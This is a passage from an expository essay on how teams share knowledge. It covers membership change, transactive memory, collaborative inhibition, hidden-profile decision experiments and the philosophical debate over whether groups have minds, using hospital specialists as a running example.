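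Replacing a member hurt the fully connected groups but helped the hub groups, which made about 1.6 fewer errors and came up with about 1.4 more ideas than hub groups that kept the same members. The main statistical result is the contrast between the two kinds of group. The harm to the fully connected groups is less certain on its own, because groups varied a lot in their number of errors.

Argote and colleagues explain the contrast by how easily a newcomer can understand the arrangement. Members who can all talk to each other develop habits that suit the particular people in the group, and a newcomer can't see these habits or easily fit into them. In a hub group, the newcomer only has to learn to send everything to the person in the middle. If the newcomer is the person in the middle, the others already know whom to write to. The message records support this explanation, since a much larger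 share of the messages in hub groups went to the new member, while members of the fully connected groups tended to write to the people they already knew.

The survey scores followed the same pattern as performance, and the difference in errors was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the scores. This is consistent with transactive memory being responsible. However, the students completed the survey after finishing both tasks, so success may have raised the ratings here too.

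A hub is not necessarily better overall. Hub groups with a newcomer did about as well as stable, fully connected groups, with slightly fewer errors and slightly fewer ideas. A hospital has little reason to make its specialists communicate through a coordinator if they stay for years, but more reason if its staff rotate every few months. The case for a coordinator when staff rotate is stronger because a central directory also helped the student consultants who had to combine facts from different departments.

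The experiment probably understates what real teams lose. The researchers gave each newcomer the departing member's special information, so no knowledge left the group for good. A geneticist who retires after thirty years takes away a great deal that nobody can write down for a successor. The students had also known each other for only half an hour, so they had little time to develop habits that a newcomer could disrupt.

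### Years of working together

Researchers have to study longer relationships in real workplaces. *Individual Experience and Experience Working Together* (Reagans, Argote and Brooks, 2005) examined records of more than a thousand hip and knee replacements at a teaching hospital. Teams finished sooner when their members had operated together more often, even after the researchers allowed for each person's experience and the number of such operations the hospital had done.

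This evidence is useful because it separates individual skill from familiarity with teammates, which usually grow together. A surgeon who has done 200 operations with the same nurse has become a better surgeon and has also got to know the nurse. If only skill mattered, the surgeon would work just as quickly with an equally experienced nurse from another team. But the hospital didn't assign people to teams at random, and people who work well together may choose to keep doing so. Speed is also only part of what matters to a patient.

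Familiarity seems to help with knowledge work too. Lewis (2004), in *Knowledge and performance in knowledge-worker teams*, followed 64 teams of business students through consulting projects. Lewis and Herndon list this among the studies in which transactive memory developed more strongly in teams whose members knew each other better. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues cite similar evidence that flight crews communicated better when they had flown together before. Cockpit procedures let two strangers set their speeds correctly, but they evidently don't provide all the benefits of having worked together.

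### When a newcomer helps

Evidence from research and development suggests that keeping the same team members is not always best for performance. Hirst, in *Effects of membership change on open discussion and team performance*, surveyed 41 research and development teams over time. More membership changes were associated with more open discussion and better performance in newly formed teams, but with less open discussion and worse performance in long-serving teams.

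A plausible reason is that a new team has few habits to lose. Its members are still working out who knows what, so they question a newcomer as they question everyone else. Members of a team that has worked together for ten years have stopped asking, and a newcomer who doesn't know their unspoken arrangements can make conversation more awkward. But Hirst did not decide which teams changed members. A long-serving team may lose people because it is already performing poorly, so the departures could be a result of poor performance as well as a cause.

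Li and van Knippenberg (2021), in *The Team Causes and Consequences of Team Membership Change*, reviewed 133 studies and found that bad experiences in a team encourage people to leave and can make it harder for newcomers to join. They concluded that a change of membership first disrupts transactive memory and coordination, but can improve performance once the team has adapted. How much it helps depends partly on how many people change, how much communication the work requires, and whether the newcomers are more skilled than the people they replace.

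Timing could therefore explain why studies disagree. A researcher who measures a team a week after someone joins may see only confusion, but six months later may see the benefit of a new perspective. The hub groups' improvement is more striking because the laboratory groups had less than an hour to adapt. However, their task rewarded new ideas, and many jobs don't.

Small changes may also give a team practice at coping with larger ones, for example by showing which jobs only an absent member can do. *Membership Matters* (Arrow and McGrath, 1993) followed 22 groups of three to five people over time and reported better performance among those that had hosted a temporary guest or had members absent. Similarly, the simulated drone crews adapted better after experimenters disrupted their usual exchanges in training.

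A hospital could try this deliberately by having a different pharmacologist sit in on every fifth case. The regular members would have to explain how they divide the work and say some of what they normally leave unsaid, and the visitor might question a habit that no longer suits their patients. The team would work more slowly on those days, and the hospital would have to decide whether being better prepared for the regular pharmacologist's departure was worth the slower work.

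## How much of what members know reaches the group

A visiting pharmacologist, like any regular member, can help only if what they know comes up in the discussion. Psychologists measure how much comes up by controlling what each person learns beforehand. In recall experiments, everyone usually studies the same material and the group then tries to reproduce it. In decision experiments, members receive partly different facts and choose between options. Groups tend to fall short in both, for different reasons.

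### What a group should be able to remember

Suppose three people study a list of words, and each has a 50% chance of recalling the word "anchor". The group misses it only if all three forget it. If their memories are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so at least one of them recalls the word with probability 0.875. More generally, if member i recalls a word with probability pᵢ, then for a group of n people:

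chance that at least one recalls it = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If three people each have an independent 50% chance of remembering any given word on a list of 40, each would average 20 words alone, and together they should produce about 35. A group can therefore do much better than any of its members without gaining anything from talking to each other.

The formula overestimates the total if people tend to remember the same things. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of recalling each easy word and a 10% chance of recalling each hard one, and half of the words are easy. Each person still remembers half of the list on average. But three people together recall 99.9% of the easy words and only 27.1% of the hard ones, which is 63.5% of the list rather than 87.5%. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by measuring the pooled benchmark from the merged answers of real people who recalled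 the material alone.

*Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples* (Barnier, Harris and colleagues, 2018) reports examples of both cases. The study tested 39 long-married Australian couples, first separately and then together. After hearing 24 words once, husbands and wives remembered an average of 8.84 each. The formula predicts 14.4 different words per couple, and their merged lists contained 13.8. Each person also named an average of 19.24 European countries out of a possible 57. The formula predicts 32 per couple, but the merged lists contained only 26.6, presumably because both partners tended to name well-known countries such as France and miss less familiar ones such as Moldova.

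### Pavitt's case against group memory

A version of this formula appeared in an older argument about whether discussion helps people solve problems. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, reanalyzed a well-known experiment in which students tried to solve three puzzles, alone or in groups of four. Three of 21 individuals solved a puzzle about getting three jealous husbands and their wives across a river, compared with three of five groups. Other researchers had credited the groups' success to interaction. Lorge and Solomon's Model A, which is the formula above with the same probability for every member, predicts that 46% of groups would succeed just because a group of four has four chances of including someone who can solve the puzzle. With only five groups, the observed 60% is not clearly better than that. Model A failed on another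 puzzle, which three groups but no individuals solved.

Their Model B divides a problem into steps that different members can solve. Suppose a puzzle has two steps, and each of three people has an independent 50% chance of solving each step. One person working alone solves the puzzle 25% of the time. Under Model A, the group succeeds only if at least one member can solve both steps, which happens 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). Under Model B, the group succeeds if at least one member can solve each step, even if it is a different member each time, which happens 77% of the time (0.875 × 0.875). The extra successes come from groups in which nobody can solve both steps, but one member solves the first and another solves the second. A group that matches Model B therefore does some of what the full-information benchmark requires, because it combines partial solutions as well as using complete ones.

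In *Do Interacting Groups Perform Better Than Aggregates of Individuals?*, the communication researcher Charles Pavitt (2003) objected that the term "transactive memory" implies a group can know everything its members know, and that it risks reviving the discredited notion of a group mind. He used Model B to reanalyse several studies in which groups had remembered more than individuals, and found that even these groups had not succeeded in pooling their members' knowledge. His closing essay, *Why We Still Have to Be Reductionists About Group Memory*, extended this conclusion to most tasks with an objective standard of performance.

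The choice between Models A and B matters less for recall than for puzzles. Remembering a single word takes one step, and the two models give the same result for one-step problems. Model B is more demanding only when different people can supply different parts of an answer.

In a reply, *Potential benefits of communication in transactive memory systems*, Andrea Hollingshead and David Brandon described communication as a valuable but imperfect tool that can help a group build an effective memory under some conditions. Both sides could be right. If a good directory raised a team's recall from 60% to 80% of the pooled benchmark, transactive memory would have helped, but the team would still fall short. Pavitt's finding is more damaging to the stronger claim that a practised team's knowledge sits in one system, because a group may never produce a fact even when one member holds it and the others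 know who does.

### Why hearing other people makes us forget

Marion and Thorley's *A meta-analytic review of collaborative inhibition and postcollaborative memory* (2016) combined 75 results from 64 studies and found that this shortfall, called collaborative inhibition, was robust. It was larger in bigger groups, among strangers, and when members could speak in any order.

The leading explanation is that people organise what they learn in their own way and then search their memories in that order. Suppose Ana learned a list of objects by imagining where each would go in her house, while Ben grouped them by type. Ana is mentally walking through her kitchen when Ben says "hammer, saw, drill". She loses her place and never recalls the objects she had put in the kitchen cupboard. The group loses nothing if Ben has already named them, but some may be objects that only Ana would have remembered.

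Several experiments support this account. In one that Guynn describes, pairs who took turns recalling words fell short of the pooled benchmark only when they could hear each other's answers, so waiting to speak did not cause the shortfall. In another, the shortfall disappeared when each group member tried to recall a different part of the list. It can also disappear when people studied the material together, or after a long delay, perhaps because their personal ways of organising the material have faded.

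The experiment in *Collaborative encoding with a new categorization task* (2024) found the shortfall again in pairs. People's recall was less organised only when they worked with a different partner from the one they had learned with, as the theory predicts. But disrupted searching may not be the only cause. Hearing some words may also suppress a person's memory of others for longer, and *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits across word lists* (2024) refers to growing evidence that several mechanisms contribute. Laziness is probably not the main one, since the shortfall persisted in experiments that gave groups more reason to try.

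Collaborative inhibition may be a smaller problem for the hospital's three specialists than for three students with the same word list. Each specialist mostly has different material to remember, as in the experiment that divided up the list. Guynn also reports that groups have not generally shown the effect on general-knowledge questions, and professional knowledge is probably more like general knowledge than like a list of words learned ten minutes ago. The problem is more likely when the specialists try to recall something they all saw, such as what a patient said on the ward.

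Group members could avoid most of this loss by writing down what they remember before they talk, then merging their notes. Discussion might still help, because Marion and Thorley found that remembering together generally improves what people can later recall alone. Group members also tend to catch each other's mistakes, which the pooled benchmark ignores because it counts only correct answers. If two doctors correctly remember a patient's allergies and a third adds one that the patient doesn't have, merging the lists without discussion would keep the mistake.

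### Friends, couples and pilots

People who know each other well might interrupt each other's memory searches less. In *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) combined 185 results from 77 articles and compared groups by how well their members knew each other. They measured the shortfall as d, the pooled benchmark minus the group's recall, divided by the typical spread of scores, so a positive d means the group recalled less than the benchmark.

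| Members | Shortfall (d) | 95% confidence interval | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.93 | 46 |
| Acquaintances | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.63 | 21 |
| Friends | 0.18 | −0.20 to 0.55 | 8 |
| Couples | −0.19 | −0.69 to 0.31 | 9 |

If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.75 means that people working alone and merging their answers would beat a group of strangers working together about 70% of the time. Luo and colleagues' meta-analysis detected no shortfall among friends or couples, but its intervals are wide enough to include a moderate shortfall for both and a substantial gain for couples.

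It is also hard to tell how much of the pattern is due to closeness. All the couples were opposite-sex, and opposite-sex pairs showed no detectable shortfall either. Couples probably made up most of those pairs, so the data can't separate the effect of closeness from the effect of pairing a man with a woman. Some of the couples were also old, and older people showed no detectable shortfall. Strangers may also have worked in larger groups, where the shortfall is greater.

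Experiments that compare friends with strangers have produced mixed results. Guynn cites some in which friends lost less than strangers, others in which they lost just as much, and studies in which married couples fell short too. In *Learning with friends and strangers*, Crompton, Wolters and MacPherson (2022) tested the related task of learning together and found that knowing one's partner didn't help younger or older adults.

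The married couples studied by Barnier and colleagues are the best-known exception to collaborative inhibition. The researchers tested husbands and wives separately, then gave them the same kinds of task to do together a week later.

| Average number recalled | Pooled | Together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 words, first attempt | 13.81 | 11.92 | −1.89 |
| 24 words, fourth attempt | 20.51 | 20.43 | −0.08 |
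| European countries | 26.56 | 29.79 | +3.23 |
| Mutual friends | 30.85 | 47.64 | +16.79 |

The couples showed the usual shortfall when they first heard a word list, but it had disappeared by the fourth attempt. Together they named 12% more countries and 54% more mutual friends than their merged individual lists had contained.

Part of these gains may come from the timing. Each person had two minutes alone and each couple had four minutes together, but people working alone spend some of their time on names their partner is also listing. Working separately, husbands and wives listed 38.5 countries between them, about 12 of which were duplicates. Together, they could have used the time spent on duplicates to think of new countries, which might explain the whole gain for countries. It can't fully explain the gain for friends, because the separate lists contained only 37.7 names even counting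 duplicates, about ten fewer than the couples produced together.

Practice could also explain the gain, since the couples always worked alone first and then had a week to think of more names. The researchers had no comparison group of couples who recalled friends and countries separately both times. About two years later, 32 of the couples still named many more friends together than they had originally named apart, so a week's practice probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the couples showed no gain on the word lists, which were new each time and so less affected by practice.

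Couples who were good at remembering together tended to remain so two years later. Their success wasn't related to how close they said they were or how long they had been married. Couples who used more strategies to organise their recall, such as agreeing to list one partner's colleagues and then the other's, gained more on the friends task and lost less on the first word list, though the correlations were modest (0.37 and 0.35). If such strategies cause the benefit, new colleagues could use them too.

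Expert pilots are a second exception, and they need not be close. Meade, Nokes and Morrow (2009), in *Expertise promotes facilitation on a collaborative memory task*, asked experienced pilots, student pilots and non-pilots to recall aviation scenarios alone or in pairs. Pairs of experts recalled more than the pooled benchmark, while collaboration tended to disrupt recall in the other groups. The experts more often repeated what their partner had said and built on it. Pilots learn to read instructions back to each other, and Barnier and colleagues suggest that this kind of communication training may be one reason for their success.

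The same researchers later studied problem-solving instead of memory, in 32 flight instructors, 32 student pilots and 32 non-pilots. The Beckman Institute (2012), where one of the researchers worked, reported that pairs of experts did better on a challenging flight problem than experts working alone, and had more constructive discussions than pairs of non-pilots.

Both studies are encouraging for professional teams, but each expert worked with another expert in the same field. A second pilot knows at once why a remark about engine pressure matters, but a geneticist may not see right away why a remark about kidneys does.

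### A decision in which everyone is misled

In most recall experiments, everyone studies the same material, so one person can remember what another forgets. But when only one specialist knows a fact, no one else can supply it if that specialist forgets.

Suppose the hospital's specialists have to choose between two treatments. Treatment B has four merits, which everyone knows. Treatment A has six, but each specialist knows only two of them.

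| | Merits of A | Merits of B |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the kidney specialist | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Known to the geneticist | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Known to the pharmacologist | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Known to at least one of them | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

If all the merits are equally important and nothing else matters, A is better by six to four. But each specialist sees B ahead by four to two. They may quickly agree on B, take their agreement as a good sign and end the discussion. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best answer appears only when people combine facts they hold separately.

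A longer discussion can still favour B. Suppose each specialist has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know. By the pooling formula, a merit of B, which all three know, has an 87.5% chance of coming up, compared with 50% for a merit of A, which only one knows. On average, they will mention 3.5 merits of B and only 3 of A, even if nobody is trying to win the argument. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus used this formula to explain why groups talk mostly about what everyone already knows.

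To see that A is better, the geneticist has to hear at least three of the four merits that only the others know. If each merit has a 50% chance of being mentioned, the chance of this is 5 in 16, or 31%. The same is true for the other two specialists. At least two of the three will see that A is better in about 30% of such meetings, assuming they listen perfectly and count every merit they know or hear about.

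### What happened when people tried it

Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced this kind of experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read the full descriptions, 83% of groups chose A. When the researchers divided the information so that no member could see A's full advantage, only 18% did.

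Discussion did little to correct members' first impressions. In one version, the facts each member received made candidate B look best. Before discussion, 25% of members preferred A and 61% preferred B. Afterwards, 24% of groups chose A and 71% chose B.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

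In a meta-analysis of right and wrong answers, "eight times less likely" normally compares odds, not percentages, so the difference in success rates is smaller than the phrase can suggest. If 83% of fully informed groups succeed, their odds are about 5 to 1. Dividing those odds by eight gives about 0.6 to 1, or a success rate of 38%. The average gap is therefore large, but smaller than in the original experiment, where the odds differed by a factor of 22.

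Recent work with people has found the same pattern. Li and colleagues had people choose a place of refuge, some with all the facts and others having to pool them in discussion. Unlike the students choosing a president, the groups that had to pool facts clearly benefited from discussion, but the odds of a correct choice were still about 2.4 times as high for those with all the facts.

Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing Groups*, gave medical cases to teams of a senior trainee doctor, a junior one and a medical student. Some details of each case went to all three members and others to only one. These teams also discussed more of the shared details than the unshared ones. The senior doctors, who led the teams, asked more questions and repeated more information than the others, so a leader may be able to keep a neglected fact in the discussion.

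### How well this measures the cost of dividing knowledge

The performance gap between groups with divided information and fully informed groups is the closest human measure of what a team loses when its knowledge is spread across its members. Both kinds of group contain similar people, do the same task and have the same facts between them, so the main difference is who knows what. The fully informed groups stand in for a broad model that has read the whole case.

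However, a fully informed group is only a loose stand-in for a single mind, because it is still a group. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 67% of individuals with all the facts preferred candidate A before discussion, compared with 83% of fully informed groups afterwards. Groups with divided information were therefore 49 percentage points behind fully informed individuals, rather than the 65 points by which they trailed fully informed groups.

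The experiments also divide facts that anyone can read and understand in a few minutes. No experiment with people has a true full-information condition for expertise, because researchers can't give one person the training of a geneticist, a pharmacologist and a kidney specialist. A student who hears that a candidate is honest knows immediately that this is a good point, but a kidney specialist who hears the name of a gene variant may need ten minutes of explanation. Teams of real specialists could therefore lose more of what their members know than these groups did.

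On the other hand, researchers design hidden profiles so that the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer. In many ordinary decisions, those facts point to the right one, and a team that shares nothing else will still choose well. If 5% of a hospital's decisions were hidden profiles and dividing the information lowered accuracy on those by 65 percentage points, overall accuracy would fall by only about 3 points. Nobody knows the true percentage, but it is probably higher for a panel of specialists than for a general clinic, because doctors tend to refer patients to such panels when the obvious facts haven't led to an answer.

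### Getting the facts out

A team can narrow the gap by making it more likely that members will mention what only they know. In the example of the two treatments, small improvements matter a great deal:

| Chance that a merit of A comes up | Chance that a given specialist sees A ahead |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 65% | 56% |
| 80% | 82% |

Announcing who knows what can bring out more of the information that only one member has. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion* (Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, 1995), groups of three discussed a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about a different suspect. Groups discussed more of the extra clues when everyone knew which member was the expert on which suspect. Telling members privately about their own expertise did little. Members who know who the expert is can ask that person for clues, and are less likely to dismiss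 a clue because nobody else has heard of it.

Hospital specialists already have public roles, so they should know better who knows what than students who don't know that their information differs. But this knowledge may not improve decisions much on its own, since Mell and colleagues' student consultants gained only a little from having a central directory of who knew what.

The wording of the task also matters. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, found that groups were more likely to identify the culprit in a mystery if they believed the clues were sufficient to solve it than if they thought they had to make a judgement. Hollingshead (1996), in *The Rank-Order Effect in Group Decision Making*, found that groups shared information more fully and chose better when they had to rank all the options instead of just picking the best. A doctor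 leading a meeting could easily ask for a ranked list of possible diagnoses. It would be harder to persuade the specialists that they already know enough between them to find the answer, since they often don't know enough.

Meeting in person may not help much. Lu and colleagues found no detectable difference between groups that met face to face and groups that communicated by computer, either in the sharing of unique facts or in the quality of decisions. Hollingshead's couples did better face to face, but they were using tone of voice and expression to judge which partner was right, and a group can't do that with a fact nobody mentions.

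Disagreement helps more reliably. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, had 135 groups of three choose between four job applicants. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best applicant. Groups that began with different favourites succeeded more often, even when all of them were wrong, and did better still when one member was already right. Disagreement made discussions more intense, which gave more facts a chance to come up. Teams whose members have come to think alike are therefore at a disadvantage.

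People may not change their minds even when all the facts are shared. *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003) reports experiments in which individuals received part of the information, formed a preference, and then saw the rest. Many kept their original choice because they judged the facts that supported it to be more important and more believable. *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) found that people paid less attention to new facts after learning what the other members preferred.

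The specialists could therefore exchange written lists of facts before anyone names a favourite treatment. They could also give the combined list to a colleague who hasn't yet formed an opinion about the patient and so has none to defend. That doctor would need to know enough about all three fields to see why each fact was on the list.

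## Whether a team's cognition makes it a mind

Groups often decide badly because facts that only one member knows never come up. That alone doesn't show that a group has no mind, since individual people also fail to think of things they know, and nobody concludes that they are mindless. Philosophers who believe that groups have cognition of their own therefore argue mainly from how a group's parts work together rather than from the quality of its decisions.

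### From a notebook to a team

The current version of the argument started with individuals. Clark and Chalmers (*The extended mind*, 1998) argued that a person's mind can include things outside the head. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Imagining a shape turned through 90 degrees takes about a second. Turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to put it in place. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no relevant difference between the implant and the button.

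Philosophers call the general rule the parity principle. If something in the world does a job that we would readily call cognitive inside the head, it is part of the cognitive process.

Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

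Otto's notebook qualifies, though not every notebook would, because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether that is necessary. They see no reason why another person couldn't play the same role. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might store some of the other's beliefs, and a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about their favorite dishes.

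The hospital's geneticist might rely on the pharmacologist in this way for drug doses. If the pharmacologist is often unavailable, or the geneticist double-checks the answers, the pharmacologist is more like a library than like Otto's notebook. But even if the arrangement meets all the conditions, it only extends the geneticist's mind into a colleague and doesn't yet create a mind that belongs to the team.

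Theiner and colleagues took that further step with a parity principle for groups. Under this principle, a group performs a cognitive process if it handles a task through a process that we would accept as cognitive if it happened in one head. They ask whether groups have particular abilities, such as remembering and solving problems, and don't try to define cognition in general. Kirk Ludwig (2015) discusses the principle at length in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*

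One of their examples is a guessing game that 106 people played in 18 groups. A computer picked a number between 51 and 100, and each member of a group entered a number from 0 to 50, trying to make the group's total match the computer's number. After each round the members learned whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. If five people hear that their total is 10 too low and each adds 10, the new total will be 40 too high. Over repeated games, some members came to react strongly to the feedback and others hardly at all, and their groups improved.

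Nobody assigned these roles, so the players seem to have learned something as a group. But smaller groups did better than larger ones, and the difficulty arose only because several people were adjusting at once. The players had learned to avoid interfering with each other, which is useful but far from reasoning.

Theiner and colleagues also cite transactive memory, including the groups that learned to build radios together. They argue that a memory system must store information from experience, make it available later, and use it to handle related situations better, and that groups whose members know who knows what can do all three.

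### Is a team's memory more than the sum of its parts?

Theiner developed this case in *Transactive Memory Systems: A Mechanistic Analysis of Emergent Group Memory* (2013). He argues that group memory is emergent but that researchers can still explain it by describing how members store, exchange and retrieve information. People often use "emergent" for things that nobody can explain from their parts, so this may sound contradictory.

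Theiner draws on the philosopher William Wimsatt, who uses "emergent" more modestly. In *Aggregativity* (Wimsatt, 1997), a property is emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, whether or not we can explain how. The opposite is an aggregative property, such as the weight of a pile of bricks, which is the sum of the bricks' weights.

An aggregative property has to pass four tests. The table applies them to the total weight of the hospital's three specialists and to how often one of them can get a needed fact from another who knows it.

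| Test | Total weight | Ability to retrieve each other's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a member for an equivalent one | Stays the same | Falls at first, because colleagues don't know what the newcomer knows |
| Change the size of the team | Changes by one person's weight | May rise if a new member brings a new field, or fall if members start leaving facts to each other |
| Split the team into a pair and a single person, measure each, and add the results | Stays the same | Falls, by an amount that depends on who is left alone |
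| Check whether the parts affect each other | They don't | One person's question can bring back another's memory, or interrupt it |

The team's memory fails every test, so it is emergent in Wimsatt's sense. The table describes what would probably happen in one imaginary team, but the radio experiments support its first row. In those experiments, groups lost the benefit of training together when the researchers reshuffled their members.

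However, many things are emergent in this sense. A bicycle also fails the tests, since you can't ride its parts separately, but nobody thinks it has a memory. Emergence can also be a disadvantage. When people recall less together than they would by merging lists they had recalled separately, the loss comes from how they interact, so it is as emergent as any gain. A group can therefore have an emergent memory and still, as Pavitt argued, fail to pool what its members know. The tests support the claim that a team's organisation gives it abilities that a list of its members would not reveal, but they can't show that those abilities amount to a mind.

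The tests are also harder to apply to a real team than to a table. In a later paper, Wimsatt warns that we easily mistake a property for an aggregative one, for example by extrapolating from one way of dividing a system to others. A hospital might change pharmacologists for a month of routine cases, see no difference, and wrongly conclude that the change would make no difference in rare cases. *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups* (2018) lists measuring genuine emergence among the field's core challenges. Kirchhoff (2016), in *Composition and transactive memory systems*, questions whether transactive memory systems have the mechanical organisation that their defenders describe.

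### A judgement that most members reject

Group decisions provide an argument that doesn't depend on memory. Suppose a committee of three doctors may approve a drug only if the patient's kidneys can clear it (P) and it won't interact with the patient's other drugs (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Third doctor | No | Yes | No |
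| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each doctor is consistent, but the majority's judgements contradict each other. Most of the doctors accept P, most accept Q, and most reject "P and Q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss ways for a group to avoid such contradictions. One is for the committee to vote only on P and Q and let the conclusion follow. It then approves the drug, although two of its three members think the drug is unsafe. With three conditions, the committee can even approve a drug that all three doctors would have refused, because if each doctor doubts a different condition, each condition still passes by two votes to one.

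The procedure also affects how often the committee is right. If each doctor has an independent 70% chance of judging each condition correctly, a majority of three is right about a single condition 78.4% of the time.

| | Vote on the conclusion | Vote on P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so the drug is safe | 48.5% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Only one condition holds, so it is unsafe | 88.6% correct | 83.1% correct |

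The same doctors with the same opinions therefore approve more safe drugs under one voting rule and block more unsafe drugs under the other. A hospital that knew everything about the doctors except their voting rule couldn't predict how well the committee would do.

List and Pettit suggest that a group with a procedure that keeps its judgements consistent can be a genuine rational agent. List adds an argument from science, which Rupert sets out in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019). He argues that some of our best social science theories treat companies and other groups as having beliefs and desires, and that we should normally accept that the things in our best theories exist. We should therefore accept, at least provisionally, that some groups have beliefs and desires.

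### Can the members explain everything?

Rupert isn't convinced that a team's cognition makes it a mind. He imagines an appeal court whose judges all vote to uphold a conviction, although none of them believes the defendant is guilty. One judge may feel bound by precedent, another may fear a riot, and a third may think that courts should decide each premise separately. These reasons explain the ruling, so attributing a belief to the court itself adds nothing to the explanation.

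The drug committee's approval can be explained the same way, by what each doctor thinks about the drug and each doctor's belief that the committee should follow its rule. The approval looks strange if we consider only their views about the drug.

List and Pettit reply that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes in such a complicated way that outsiders often have to deal with the group as an agent. Rupert finds this puzzling, because their own procedures show exactly whom to persuade. Anyone who wanted the committee to refuse the drug would only have to change the mind of one of the two doctors who accepted P. Rupert points out that the American lobbying industry relies on this kind of observation.

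His earlier essay *Against Group Cognitive States* (Rupert) applies the same reasoning to the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system". If Microsoft hires Sally for the project, the decisions and messages of its staff explain why she got a letter and an office key. The sentence about Microsoft may still be true, just as "the average American family has 3.14 members" can be true even though no family has 3.14 members.

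Robert Goldstone, Todd Gureckis and the philosopher Bryce Huebner object that this reasoning would abolish individual minds too. Neurons could in principle explain everything Sally does, so by the same logic she would have no beliefs. Rupert answers that neuroscience and psychology are different sciences, and that psychology finds patterns in behaviour that would look like a jumble if described in terms of neurons. But a group belief is supposed to be the same kind of thing as the members' beliefs, which already explain the group's behaviour. Each of us also has some first-hand evidence of having a mind.

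This answer works well when the members' beliefs neatly explain the outcome, as they do for three doctors and one vote. It is less convincing for groups that outlast their members. A court might follow the same line of precedent for a century, even though every judge is replaced several times and their reasons vary. A historian who listed each judge's reasons might miss that the court would probably have ruled the same way with different judges. Rupert thinks a similar pattern justifies talking about beliefs as well as neurons. He could still say that each new judge learned to respect precedent, and that nothing else kept the rulings consistent.

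Huebner also points out that parts of one person's mind carry information that the whole person has too. If you see the edge of a table, part of your visual system also represents that edge. So even if a team's members represent something, that doesn't rule out the group representing it too. Rupert replies that a person's thinking is just the activity of these parts. But a defender of group minds could likewise say that a team's thinking is just the activity of its members.

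In *Macrocognition* (2014), Huebner builds on this picture of an individual mind as many specialised systems that pass information to each other, and argues that some groups have enough of the same structure to count as minds. He excludes organisations, even successful ones, that merely carry out the plans of a few powerful people, and crowds whose behaviour results from simple rules that each person follows. On that view, even a large company has no mind of its own if it does whatever its founder wants.

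### Several agents or one?

Ludwig thinks ordinary language misleads us here. If four people lift a piano, "they lifted the piano" is true because each of them helped lift it, and nobody infers that there is a fifth lifter. Similarly, "they solved the problem" means that each of them contributed to solving it, and doesn't imply an additional thinker, even when none of them could have solved it alone. Ludwig imagines a problem that takes three people a lifetime each, with each one starting where the last one stopped. They solve it together but are never alive at the same time, so there is never a group that could be thinking about it.

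He also finds fault with the parity principle for groups, whichever way "the same process" is defined. If any process with the same inputs and outputs counts as the same, the principle ignores what happens in between, which most philosophers have long agreed matters to whether something is thinking. If the steps in between must also match, imagining them in a head doesn't help, because we would still have to know whether those steps were cognitive, which is what the principle was supposed to tell us.

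That is a serious problem for the principle. Theiner and colleagues say that anyone who rules out group cognition in advance has to explain why cognition should be limited to one level of organisation. But Ludwig accepts that a group could in principle be a thinker, and denies only that these examples show any group to be one.

A better reply is to compare how individuals and groups get from input to output. Goldstone and Theiner (2017), in *The Multiple Interactive Levels of Cognition (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, look for the same mechanisms in both. One is lateral inhibition, in which each option weakens its rivals until only one is left. This happens in networks of neurons, and something similar may happen when supporters of one plan discourage supporters of another. This comparison avoids Ludwig's objection because it concerns the steps between input and output.

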